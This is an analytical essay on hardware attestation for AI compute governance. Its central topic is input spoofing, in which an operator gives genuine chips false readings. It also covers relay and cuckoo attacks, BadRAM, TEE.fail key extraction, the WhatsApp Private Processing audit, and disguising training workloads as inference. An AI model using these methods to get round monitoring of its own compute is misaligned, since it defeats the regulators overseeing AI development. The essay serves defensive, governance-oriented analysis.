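# Input spoofing and the limits of hardware attestation for AI compute governance

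## Hardware attestation and what AI regulators want from it

In hardware attestation, a computer chip signs a statement about its identity and the software loaded on it. Anyone who can check the signature can learn something about a machine they cannot inspect. Cloud companies already sell this to customers who want to know what is running on a rented server. Some researchers now propose using it to govern artificial intelligence. AI chips would sign statements about where they are, how heavily they are used and what they train, and a government or treaty body would check the statements. Such a scheme can fail through input spoofing, which means giving genuine, correctly working hardware false data or a false environment so that it signs a misleading result.

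The operator owns or runs the chips and may want to mislead the verifier. The verifier is the regulator, treaty body or auditor that checks the operator's claims.

### From a fused key to a signed report

The procedure begins in the factory. NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used for AI training, burns a unique secret key into each of its recent data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic) and issues a certificate for that key. NVIDIA publishes few of the details, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs how this works on the H100 from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted traffic. Only one security engine on the chip can access the key. Engineers call the key and its surrounding circuitry the root of trust, because every statement the chip later signs depends on them. The verifier has no practical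 way to test the root of trust from outside and has to trust the manufacturer.

When the chip powers on, it starts its software in stages, and each stage measures the next before handing over control. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference description, gives the example of an ordinary computer. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader (the small program that finds and starts the operating system), and the bootloader measures the operating system's core. Because each program is measured before it runs, it cannot rewrite its own measurement, provided that the measurement is stored where the program cannot change it.

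Many designs keep this record in a special register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. Each addition follows the rule

new value = H(old value ‖ H(next component)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined end to end". Because the old value goes into the new one, a malicious program that loads late in the sequence can extend the record but cannot turn it back into the value that an honest start would have produced. One number ends up standing for the whole sequence of software, in order.

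A signed copy of that number would still be easy to abuse, because the operator could save a good report on Monday and present it every day afterwards. So the verifier first sends a nonce, a fresh random number. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI inside protected hardware, describes how an NVIDIA GPU places the nonce in its report alongside the evidence and signs the whole report with an attestation key. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives this key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip itself), then certifies it with the fused identity key.

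The verifier does its checks last. On the H100, it follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own copy of the root because a compromised driver on the operator's machine could supply a false one. It uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any of the certificates have been revoked, and it checks the signature on the report. It also compares the report's 64 measurement records with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for that version of the firmware and driver, and fails the chip if any record doesn't match.

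Suppose an operator, Halden Compute, tells a verifier, the Chip Inspectorate (both invented), that a certain GPU in its server hall runs approved firmware. At noon on Tuesday the Inspectorate sends a nonce. It receives a report that contains the nonce, with certificates that lead to NVIDIA and measurements that all match the approved firmware. The Inspectorate can now conclude that a genuine NVIDIA GPU started with approved firmware and signed this report after noon on Tuesday. If Halden had installed altered firmware, a measurement would have differed. A report saved from Monday would have contained the wrong nonce, and a software imitation of a GPU would have had no NVIDIA certificate.

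That is a strong result for a few kilobytes of data, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that a nonce dates only the signature, so the values it covers may be older. The Inspectorate's measurements may date from the GPU's last restart, weeks earlier.

### Security chips, enclaves and confidential GPUs

Several kinds of hardware use the same procedure. One is the trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security chip, usually on a computer's main circuit board, that stores measurements and signs them on request. Birkholz and colleagues note that another component has to supply those measurements, so they treat the TPM and that component as a single attesting unit. If the component supplies false measurements, even a perfect TPM is of little use to a verifier.

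A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area inside a processor that isolates code and data from whoever administers the machine and can attest to what was loaded there. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives the examples of phones, which use TEEs to handle fingerprints and cryptographic keys, and cloud providers, which sell them as "confidential computing". Intel's older version, SGX, protects a single application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, never holds. Researchers have broken both generations many times, but developers can move ordinary software into the newer kind without rewriting it, a major practical advantage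 that Gloria Z (2026) stresses in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

GPU confidential computing extends this protection to the chips that do the AI work. NVIDIA introduced it with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU has to work with a protected virtual machine on the central processor. The virtual machine encrypts its data and leaves it in a shared buffer, and the GPU fetches the data and decrypts it internally, so someone tapping the connection sees only ciphertext. Software in the virtual machine usually challenges the GPU. An outside verifier can then receive two reports together, one from the processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU about itself.

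Neither report automatically covers the AI model. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that a particular model version can be attested only if someone has arranged for the model file itself to be measured, which not every deployment does. Where the file is measured, a third party could confirm that a given output came from a given model. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the large cloud services do not yet offer this. Google and Amazon both rent out protected machines, but neither provides protected execution through the interface of its main AI service.

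### How many GPUs the protection can cover

Protection for one GPU would be of limited interest to a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers typically train frontier models on very large clusters, sometimes with more than 100,000 H100s. It therefore matters whether confidential computing works across many GPUs, and much of the governance literature is now out of date on this point.

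Older sources describe this protection as limited to a single GPU. Gu and colleagues could place only one of their server's eight H100s in a protected virtual machine. As late as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) called the lack of multi-GPU support the technology's central limitation, citing an earlier paper. Hopper did have an eight-GPU mode, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that it leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted.

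NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts that traffic. Support came in stages, which may explain some of the confusion. Nertney and Mandakolathur described the eight-GPU mode in August 2025, but NVIDIA's release notes from that month still listed the B200, a Blackwell chip, for single-GPU use only. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed a working eight-GPU system with a newer driver.

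By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had measured how much the protection slows computation. For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), they ran the same workloads on one eight-GPU server with the protection on and off. Well-configured inference (running a finished model) lost about 1 to 3 per cent of its speed. Training lost 10 to 13 per cent, all of it in the encrypted exchanges between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market, and they measured the slowdown without testing whether the protection holds. NVIDIA's own inference results are, if anything, slightly less flattering. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, but its table shows throughput losses between 1 and 7.5 per cent.

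A training cluster is much larger than eight GPUs. NVIDIA says that its Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 central processors, and the company has a solution for several machines. But two of its engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), told a conference in June that they are still working on problems that include tying separate components into one trusted system. The risks they have in mind include relay, in which an operator passes the verifier's challenge to a genuine device other than the one under test. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. As of late 2026, multi-GPU support exists, but the evidence falls well short of showing that a regulator could attest an entire frontier training run.

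### What regulators would ask the chips to show

Data, algorithms and finished models are hard for governments to regulate because they are information and easy to copy. Ansari summarises three reasons to regulate computing power, or "compute", instead: large training runs can be detected because they draw a great deal of electricity in a physical building, sellers can deny chips to particular buyers, and operations can be counted. O'Gara and colleagues add that a handful of companies control the supply chain, and that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for them need not affect ordinary electronics. However, compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations, which attestation cannot address, and newer training methods spread the work over distant sites.

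Researchers use the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for functions built into or around a chip to serve these purposes. Some would need only new software on existing chips, while others, such as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would add a guard processor beside the AI chip. In most proposals, a verifier would rely on one or more of three claims.

The claim about location matters most for export control. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that smugglers and middlemen have diverted chips on a large scale. Ansari observes that the restrictions rely on someone being able to check where a chip is after its sale but provide no way to do so. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, is one attempt to require location checks. Honest owners might also welcome these checks as a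 cheap way to show that they still have their chips.

Domestic rules raise the question of how much computing an operator has done, and for what. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). US Executive Order 14110 required reports above 10^26 until its revocation in January 2025. Both relied on figures that developers reported about themselves. The sum that a verifier would like to check is simple:

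C = N × r × u × t,

where C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, r the peak speed of each, u the fraction of that speed in actual use, and t the time. Suppose Halden Compute has 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and keeps them 40 per cent busy. It passes the European threshold in about 29 days. Attestation is good evidence for r, because it confirms the model of chip. A registry of sales might supply N. The values of u and t have to come from readings of what the machines are doing, and a further judgement has to sort training from inference, or from weather simulation.

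The remaining claim is about the training itself, including which data went in, whether the developer ran a required safety test, and whether the declared model is the one that came out. Domestic regulators might want this, but treaty proposals depend on it most. Ansari surveys several, including one for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Gloria Z divides a treaty verifier's job into checking that declarations are accurate, that the declared work obeys the rules, and that no relevant chip or computation is missing from the declarations. A treaty would thus need all three claims at once, and from the governments with the strongest reasons to cheat. It would also need them soonest, while depending heavily on the least finished technology. Ansari rates counters built into the chip and cryptographic proof of training as still requiring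 research and development.

### The owner as the suspect

The hardware was designed to protect cloud customers, not to serve regulators. Nertney and Mandakolathur list NVIDIA's main goals for confidential computing as keeping the host from reading or altering a customer's code and data, and protecting against basic physical attacks. Attestation reassures the customer renting the machine about the cloud company hosting it.

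Hardware attestation is designed for machines whose operators may be hostile, which suits a regulator, but the regulator may face a stronger adversary than the commercial design allows for. A cloud company has a business to lose and mostly modest motives to attack. NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from what the design defends against, and Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the chip package. In Gloria Z's treaty scenario, the adversary is a state that may have had the chips in its own buildings before any inspector arrived, and may also have influence over the manufacturer. Nearly every chip that interests an AI regulator is on someone else's premises. Birkholz and colleagues remark that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, which is why an organisation may trust devices on its own premises and distrust identical ones elsewhere.

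Cloud computing and AI governance also differ in who controls the workload, a less obvious difference that would remain even if nobody could open the chip. In the cloud, the customer who relies on the attestation also writes the program and brings the data. A hospital analysing its own scans has no motive to feed its program fake ones. Under AI governance, the operator being checked is both customer and host, and supplies the program, the data and the building. The encryption that keeps out a prying host also keeps out the regulator. In full confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs switch off their performance counters because the counts could reveal what a customer is doing, and those counts are close to what a verifier of total compute would want to read. Gloria Z adds that an operator could start a second protected virtual machine next to the attested one and run whatever it liked there.

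According to Birkholz and colleagues, attestation requires a device to collect evidence in a way that prevents whatever is being examined from supplying false values about itself. A chip can come close to meeting this requirement for firmware because it hashes the actual bytes. It has no comparable access to its own location or the origin of a training file. That information reaches the signing hardware through cables, clocks, files and software that the operator controls, so a genuine signature does not by itself show that the information is true.

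## What a signed report proves, and what counts as input spoofing

One can write down exactly what a valid report supports, and the claim is narrow. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* gives a version for a public program, f, that runs inside a TEE, takes an input x and returns an output y. The hardware records the program's measurement, m, as the program loads. When f finishes, it hashes x and y together, and the TEE platform signs the result with an attestation key, K. With the verifier's nonce n added, the report is

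report = Sign_K(m, H(x, y), n).

On top of the usual checks on K, m and n, the verifier confirms that the hash matches the x and y it received. If everything matches, it may conclude:

*A device holding key K, running software with measurement m, produced output y from input x, and signed the result after the verifier sent n.*

The verifier's only reason to believe that the hash covers the real input and output is that the code of f puts them there, so someone must have read that code.

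Ordinary attestation certifies which software is installed but guarantees nothing about what the device computes afterwards (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, *VECODI*, 2026). *VECODI* uses a stronger form called proof of execution. The root of trust monitors a named function as it runs, aborts it if anything interferes, and signs only if the function finishes after the challenge arrived. The signature covers the challenge and the function's code, input and output. On a small development board, this added 0.83 milliseconds (0.07 per cent) to each run of an AI model. The H100's report on its own firmware is ordinary attestation, so a regulator who wants to know what a GPU computed needs approved software in addition to that report.

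The conclusion is very solid within its limits. *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve* (2025) contains a machine-checked proof that forging an attestation is no easier than breaking the digital signature, provided that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Simple experiments also support it. *Proof-of-Guardrail* reports that verification caught the change in all 210 trials, of which 10 altered the program code, 100 altered a byte in the report and 100 altered the response. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* describes a similar test on an emulated TPM, in which different checks caught a swapped model measurement, a replayed report and a forged outcome. An emulated chip can test the protocol but not the strength of real hardware.

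None of these tests gave an honest program a false x. Every check would have passed.

### The missing premise

A regulator seldom cares about x and y for their own sake. It wants a fact about the world, such as whether Halden Compute performed more than 10^25 operations in November. Getting from the signed report to that fact takes two further premises:

- The input premise: x is true, complete, and comes from the thing it is supposed to describe.
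- The program premise: whenever the input premise holds, f gives the right answer to the regulator's question.

The verifier can examine the program premise by reading and testing f, and may find that it is weak. The system in *Proof-of-Guardrail* proves that a safety filter ran, but in the paper's tests one filter, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54 per cent of the unsafe content. The paper concludes that proof of execution should not be advertised as proof of safety. Anyone with the code can discover such a weakness, but the code, the measurement and the signature provide no evidence about the input premise.

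Suppose the Chip Inspectorate approves a program that adds up activity readings from Halden's 10,000 GPUs and has the hardware sign the monthly total. The GPUs ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed throughout November, which comes to about 1.04 × 10^25 operations, just over the European threshold. If Halden gives the program readings half as high as the real ones, the signed total is 5.2 × 10^24, and x is untrue. If Halden supplies accurate readings for only 9,000 of the GPUs, the total is 9.3 × 10^24, and x is incomplete. If Halden supplies genuine readings from October, when the GPUs were less busy, x describes the wrong month, and the nonce doesn't help because it dates only the signature. In all three cases the program adds correctly and the Inspectorate receives a validly signed report with a false total for November.

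Input spoofing occurs when an operator deliberately supplies misleading inputs while the hardware, the key and the code are all sound. A broken sensor would mislead the Inspectorate in the same way, and the signature would not show whether the cause was spoofing or a fault. A regulator would need to establish which it was when deciding on a penalty.

*Attestation* (Coker, Guttman and colleagues, 2008) defines attestation as making a claim about a target by supplying evidence for it, and reserves the word "measure" for collecting evidence by direct, local observation. By that standard, a chip measures its own firmware, but a chip that signs a file of readings supplied by Halden has measured only the file. The paper also calls for the information to be fresh and comprehensive, and for the meaning of each claim to be explicit. Birkholz and colleagues add that evidence must be securely tied to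 the environment it describes, or a verifier could accept claims that came from a different, more trustworthy environment.

Writing on AI governance sometimes skips this step. *Beyond Training* distinguishes monitoring, by which a regulator learns what happened, from verification, by which the regulator confirms that the monitoring report is true. Yet the first verification mechanism it lists is a TEE that attests to its initial state, its code and the integrity of its computation. All three can be sound even when the monitoring report is false. A signature shows that the holder of K made a statement, but the statement is credible only if the holder had access to the facts.

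### Neighbouring failures

An operator can mislead a verifier in other ways. People who write about attestation being "spoofed" often conflate these methods, but each needs a different defence.

| Failure | What is wrong | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input spoofing | The data or surroundings given to a sound chip | Halden halves the readings it gives to the approved program, and the chip signs the total | Readings from a source the operator does not control; comparison with independent evidence |
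| Key extraction | The signing key is no longer secret | Halden takes the key out of one GPU and signs reports on an ordinary computer | Physical protection, tamper-evident housing, revocation of exposed keys |
| Altered code | The program differs from the approved one | Halden edits the program so that it halves the total itself | Comparison of the measurement with the reference value |
| Replay of an old answer | The report is out of date | Halden sends October's signed report again in November | A nonce |
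| Relay | The wrong chip answers | The Inspectorate challenges a GPU in Halden's hall, and one in another country replies | A register of each chip's key; limits on response time |
| Workload disguise | True readings suggest the wrong conclusion | Halden reshapes a training run so that its power use looks like inference | Classifiers tested against disguises; recomputation of declared work |
| Undeclared hardware | Some chips are missing from the verifier's list | Halden trains a model on 1,000 GPUs that it never registered | Sales registries, inspections, power monitoring of whole sites |

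The defences against altered code and replay work on the report itself, so the Inspectorate can apply them from its own office at almost no cost. Key extraction is the most damaging attack listed. Anyone who holds an extracted key, as in the TEE.fail attack of 2025, can sign any combination of m, x and y, so the verifier can no longer rely on any part of its conclusion. Input spoofing leaves that conclusion true, which makes it harder to notice afterwards. No key turns up where it shouldn't be, and an inspector who opens the chip finds nothing wrong.

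Forged telemetry is input spoofing by this definition if the operator's software changes the readings before a sound program signs them. The line between incomplete inputs and undeclared hardware is less obvious, since both leave chips out of the total. If the 1,000 missing GPUs are on the Inspectorate's register, the approved program was supposed to cover them, and Halden has spoofed the program's input. The Inspectorate can catch this by comparing the number of GPUs reported with the number registered. If the GPUs were never registered, no signed statement covers them, and better attestation of the registered chips won't reveal them. A second virtual machine beside the attested one raises the same difficulty inside a single computer.

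### A setting outside the measurement

The definition assumes that the code is sound, which verifiers judge from the launch measurement. Gloria Z argues that this measurement has to cover every component that influences how the system behaves, including settings as well as programs, and calls this requirement measurement completeness. Gloria Z suspects that gaps in the measurement are the most likely way for such systems to fail, because an adversary can exploit one without breaking any cryptography, and points to the security firm Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp, which heavily emphasized such gaps.

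Meta built a service called Private Processing to offer AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries, without being able to read the messages. The AI models run inside protected virtual machines on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and a user's phone checks the attestation before it sends anything. Meta hired Trail of Bits to review the service before launch. Six consultants spent February 2025 on the review, with full access to the source code, and assumed that the attackers were Meta insiders. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) lists 28 findings, including eight high-severity ones.

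Two of the findings concern data that the measurement did not cover. The system loaded some configuration settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), a malicious insider could have used such a setting to make the protected machine load unapproved code, which might then have recorded users' messages, and the attestation would still have passed. The measurement also left out the tables that the hypervisor supplies to describe the hardware to the operating system. False tables could have led the virtual machine to open its protected memory to devices that did not exist.

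Meta fixed both problems before launch. The system now rejects settings outside a narrow range of safe values, and a new bootloader checks the hardware tables as part of the measured boot, so tampering changes the measurement. Trail of Bits later wrote that Meta had patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. But in the August 2025 report, Hess and colleagues count 16 findings as resolved, four as partly resolved and eight as unresolved. Two of the partly resolved findings were high severity.

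Both findings resemble input spoofing, because the hardware, the key and the measured code were genuine and the operator supplied something false. The hardware tables in particular fit the definition almost word for word. In practice, though, both findings are closer to altered code, because the verifier could have caught them by hashing more. Somebody can decide in advance what a start-up setting or a hardware table should be, publish that value and compare. Nobody can do this for Halden's activity readings, because the right value is whatever the GPUs actually did in November. Hashing a false reading only proves that it hasn't changed since it was hashed.

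Some settings are borderline cases. Suppose the Inspectorate's program has a setting for the number of GPUs in the hall, and Halden sets it to 9,000. Adding the setting to the measurement would show the Inspectorate that the program used the figure 9,000, but not how many GPUs are in the hall.

Even a complete measurement has to leave some things out. *Proof-of-Guardrail* measures only the public program around the developer's AI agent, because the agent itself is a trade secret. This is safe as long as the agent cannot interfere with the program, so the paper suggests admitting only prompts and no executable code. Trail of Bits similarly recommends that whatever a TEE loads be either measured at the start or treated as potentially hostile. Hashes can mislead even for the parts that are measured. Gloria Z warns that a careless method of hashing a model could give two quite different models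 the same hash, even if the hash function works perfectly. Coker and colleagues noted in 2008 that simple hashing also cannot capture the state of a running program, so measuring that state requires tools designed for the program's structure.

Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws were gaps in implementation and deployment, not in the idea of a TEE. That is reassuring for private messaging, but it applies only partly to AI governance. WhatsApp's users need to know what the code will do with their messages, and complete measurement and careful review can largely establish this. A regulator also needs to know about things that happen outside the code.

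### True readings and true answers

In workload disguise the readings are accurate, which is why Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, treat it separately from forgery. They clamped a current probe to a GPU's power supply and trained a classifier to tell training from inference. Then, acting as a dishonest operator, they changed the training so that its power use looked more like inference. The probe still recorded the real current every time, so if the classifier was fooled, x was true and the program premise had failed.

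Disguised workloads and forged readings need different remedies. A more secure sensor does not help against a disguise, because even a perfect sensor would accurately record the disguised workload, but a better classifier may detect it. Gargiulo and Kulp argue that improving the classifier will not help if the operator can forge readings or replay old ones. Their four disguises also slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent compared with ordinary full training of the same model, while changing a number in a file before a chip signs it does not slow training at all.

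An accurate report can also come from the wrong chip. Hess and colleagues found that Private Processing's attestation was not tied to Meta's machines, so a phone would accept a valid report from any genuine AMD processor of the right type. An attacker could therefore have used a processor compromised elsewhere, as heise online's *Writing Help* explains. Birkholz and colleagues had warned against relying on this kind of check alone. They write that a company may be happy to confirm that a laptop is healthy and from a known manufacturer, but it usually wants to admit only the laptops it owns.

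A relay attack breaks the last part of the input premise, because the answer comes from a different chip than the one it is supposed to describe. It has its own row in the table because the operator gives the answering chip no false data. The chip's report about itself is accurate, but the verifier is wrong about which chip produced it. A register of keys is the natural remedy. Hess and colleagues advised Meta to enrol only processors with a documented chain of custody, to confirm that it physically held each one, and to add tamper-evident protection to the servers. Meta has since published the identities of its authorised machines in external logs.

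An AI regulator can use a register of chip keys to tell which chip signed a reply, but not where the chip was at the time. If a GPU in Halden's hall is registered under key 4417 and a reply arrives signed with that key, the Inspectorate knows that the right GPU replied, but Halden may have moved it to another country last week.

### What mathematics can check

The Inspectorate can check some inputs without trusting the operator. If Halden commits to a training file by publishing its hash, the Inspectorate can later confirm that an attested program used exactly that file. If Halden declares that a certain model turned input x into output y, the Inspectorate can run the model on x and compare. Gloria Z describes schemes in which an auditor picks declared computations at random and reruns them inside a TEE, so that the company's data stay private. Halden then risks being caught if it makes a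 false declaration, however carefully it has prepared its records.

To recompute a run, the auditor needs its settings and the exact state of the random number generator at the start, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Even then the numbers may differ, because computers round as they go and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 if the computer adds from the left, since each 4 is rounded away, but 1,010 if it adds the two 4s first. GPUs split long sums among many small processors and do not always combine the parts in the same order. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* therefore limits exact recomputation to cases where the whole numerical procedure is fixed in advance.

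Even a perfect rerun checks only the step from x to y. It cannot show that x was the only file Halden trained on, or that the text in it came from licensed books rather than another company's model. A hash identifies the bytes in a file but doesn't record where they came from. The book publisher's signature on the file would help, but the Inspectorate would then rely on the publisher's honesty about the contents.

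A hash is even less able to verify where a GPU is or how much power it drew, because no calculation on the data reveals either. Designers can change who takes a reading, though, and the best example so far is time. Birkholz and colleagues observed in 2023 that many TEEs had no clock of their own and had to get the time from an untrusted outside source. The October 2026 revision of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a way round this. AMD's processors give each protected virtual machine a counter of elapsed time that the hypervisor cannot influence, and the virtual machine sets its clock at start-up from an authenticated time service on the network. The verifier then has to trust AMD and the time service instead of the host machine, which is an improvement when the host is under suspicion.

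Kiri and colleagues do something comparable for sensors. Their protected program reads the camera directly, so malicious software elsewhere on the device cannot substitute another picture. However, they exclude physical attacks from their threat model and assume that the sensor is properly configured, and whoever controls what is in front of the camera still chooses the input x.

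## False inputs and stolen keys in security chips and processor enclaves

Computer makers relied on the assumption that a chip's inputs are genuine long before anyone proposed attesting AI chips. Researchers have since broken that assumption in several products, and the repairs show which false inputs a chip can be made to detect. In 2025, researchers also extracted secrets, including signing keys, from server processors whose owners have physical access to the hardware, a weakness that no software update can fully fix.

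### What firmware reports to a security chip

A TPM records whatever measurements it receives, and at start-up the first comes from firmware on the main board. Kauer's 2007 paper *OSLO* described bugs in systems, including Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption, that depended on such records.

Kauer's remedy used newer processors that could start a chosen program in a protected environment and send its hash to the TPM themselves. Kauer built the first publicly available bootloader to use AMD's version of this feature. The TPM still records whatever it receives, but the hash now comes from hardware that is harder to corrupt than firmware, and fewer components have to be trusted.

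### The cuckoo problem

A verifier can also receive an accurate report from the wrong TPM. *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) calls this a cuckoo attack. In its example, Alice wants to know whether her PC is running software she can trust. She sends it a challenge from a device she trusts, such as her phone, and gets back a report with a certificate. The certificate shows that a genuine TPM replied but not which one. If malware on the PC has passed her challenge to a machine the attacker owns, Alice receives an accurate report about that machine. She then types her secrets into the infected PC.

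Parno wrote out Alice's reasoning in predicate logic to find the faulty step, which turned out to be this rule:

CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c)

In words, if computer c reports that it contains TPM t, then it does. The rule leads to a contradiction. Alice's PC is safe in her house, so any TPM inside it should be trustworthy, and the PC reports that the attacker's TPM is inside it. But that TPM is really in the attacker's machine, where nobody should trust it. Parno's solution is to get the information from someone other than the computer:

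TrustedPerson(p) ∧ PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) → On(t, c)

A manufacturer could print a code for the TPM's key on the computer's case, and Alice could photograph it. Parno also considered a port wired directly to the TPM. Neither option satisfied him entirely, because an attacker could cover the code on a public kiosk and a new port would need the whole industry's cooperation. Timing the reply did not work either, because TPMs of that period took half a second or more to identify themselves, and light can circle the earth about four times while an average TPM computes a signature.

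The Chip Inspectorate's register of chip keys is Parno's solution on a larger scale. But Alice had an advantage that the Inspectorate lacks, because she could vouch for the physical safety of her own computer. Parno's model contains a further rule for everyone else:

On(t, c) ∧ ¬PhysSecure(c) → ¬TrustedT(t)

The Inspectorate cannot trust a TPM in a computer that is not physically secure, because the TPM's designers kept it cheap by defending it only against software attacks. Halden's hall may keep burglars out, but Halden, the suspect, still has physical access to the chip. The register solves the cuckoo problem by letting the Inspectorate identify the chip correctly, but it does not stop Halden from tampering with it.

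Engineers are still developing defenses against relay attacks. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a protocol for attesting programs that connect to a TEE, makes resistance to relay one of its four security requirements. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) addresses a version of the problem that affects online services. A user's software may find that a service's identity and an attestation report are both valid, but the user is protected only if both belong to the same machine. Both papers bind the identities together cryptographically, so that evidence from one machine is not accepted for another.

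### Answers from a hostile operating system

By 2013 researchers had proposed several systems for running a trusted program on an untrusted operating system. These systems stopped the kernel, the operating system's core, from directly tampering with the program. But the program still relied on the kernel for services such as opening a file, and it used the results the kernel returned. *Iago Attacks* (Checkoway and Shacham, 2013) showed that a malicious kernel could subvert a protected program merely by choosing the numbers it returned.

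An ordinary attestation would not reveal this, because the program's code is unchanged. Designers responded by moving operating-system functions into the protected area and treating anything that still came from outside as suspect. A confidential virtual machine runs its own kernel, so measured code handles most of the program's requests. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, adds a misbehaving host to the kernel's list of possible attackers.

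Treating the host's answers as untrusted helps only if the program can detect a wrong one. A program that requests a file from the host can compare the file's hash with one it already holds. A program in a TEE without a clock has nothing to compare the host's time with, and AMD's protected counter helps by letting it track time without relying on the host. Halden's activity readings are more like the time than the file, because the program has little to check them against.

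### Memory that misstated its size

Each memory module in a server stores a description of itself, including its size, and AMD's processors used to accept that description without checking it. In December 2024 researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham published BadRAM, which showed that a module could undermine the processor's memory protection by overstating its size. They reported that they could fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into any virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV technology. The attack cost less than $10, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*.

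AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* classes the flaw as improper validation of an input, which is almost how a manufacturer would define input spoofing. A protected address and an unprotected one may lead to the same physical location in memory. AMD's updated firmware checks for such overlaps, and a new field in the attestation report shows that this check has finished since the last restart and found none. A verifier previously had to assume there were no overlaps, but can now reject any machine whose report lacks this confirmation.

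The attack was much less effective on Intel's processors, where it exposed only patterns of memory access and not the data, according to heise online's *BadRAM*. Intel (2026) says its firmware checks for overlapping addresses before it enables confidential computing. This check may explain the difference.

BadRAM begins with a spoofed input, a false description of the hardware. This description gave the researchers access to memory that the processor was supposed to protect, and they used that access to control what the report contained. The verifier could then no longer rely even on the measurement m. A false input about the hardware can thus do far more damage than a false activity reading, which makes one answer wrong but leaves the rest of the report intact.

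A false input is also easier to fix. A processor can test its own memory, so it could always have detected the false input. A flaw that researchers at ETH Zurich reported to AMD was similarly fixable. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the firmware had not verified that a setting for routing traffic to devices was locked, so an administrator could change it and potentially compromise a protected virtual machine. AMD issued updated firmware, and a verifier can tell from the attestation report whether a machine has the update.

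### The keys taken in 2025

Researchers published two physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, around the end of September 2025 and a third, TEE.fail, on 28 October. All three work because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, meaning the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext as long as the key is unchanged. Someone with physical access can exploit that regularity without breaking the cipher.

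Battering RAM affected Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP on machines with an older type of memory. Like BadRAM, it made several memory addresses point to the same location, but this time AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) offered no fix. WireTap extracted a signing key from SGX. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel's own verification software accepted attestation reports forged with the key, and the researchers used one to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX for privacy, and obtain its central secret.

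*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to the newer memory in current servers. The attack cost under $1,000, whereas earlier research had put the cost at about $170,000. The outcomes for Intel, AMD and NVIDIA differ in ways that matter to a verifier, though the press often described the result as a defeat for all three.

The most serious case involved Intel. Chuang and colleagues took a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date, and extracted the key its processor uses to certify its attestation keys. With that key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report without protected hardware. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected.

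On AMD machines, the researchers extracted signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine, but not the processor's own attestation key. The attestation report may therefore still be genuine. But users often rely on the report to confirm that a key belongs to the attested program, and anyone who steals that key may be able to impersonate the program. *Session Attestation* notes that such stolen credentials allow relay or substitution attacks on some existing designs.

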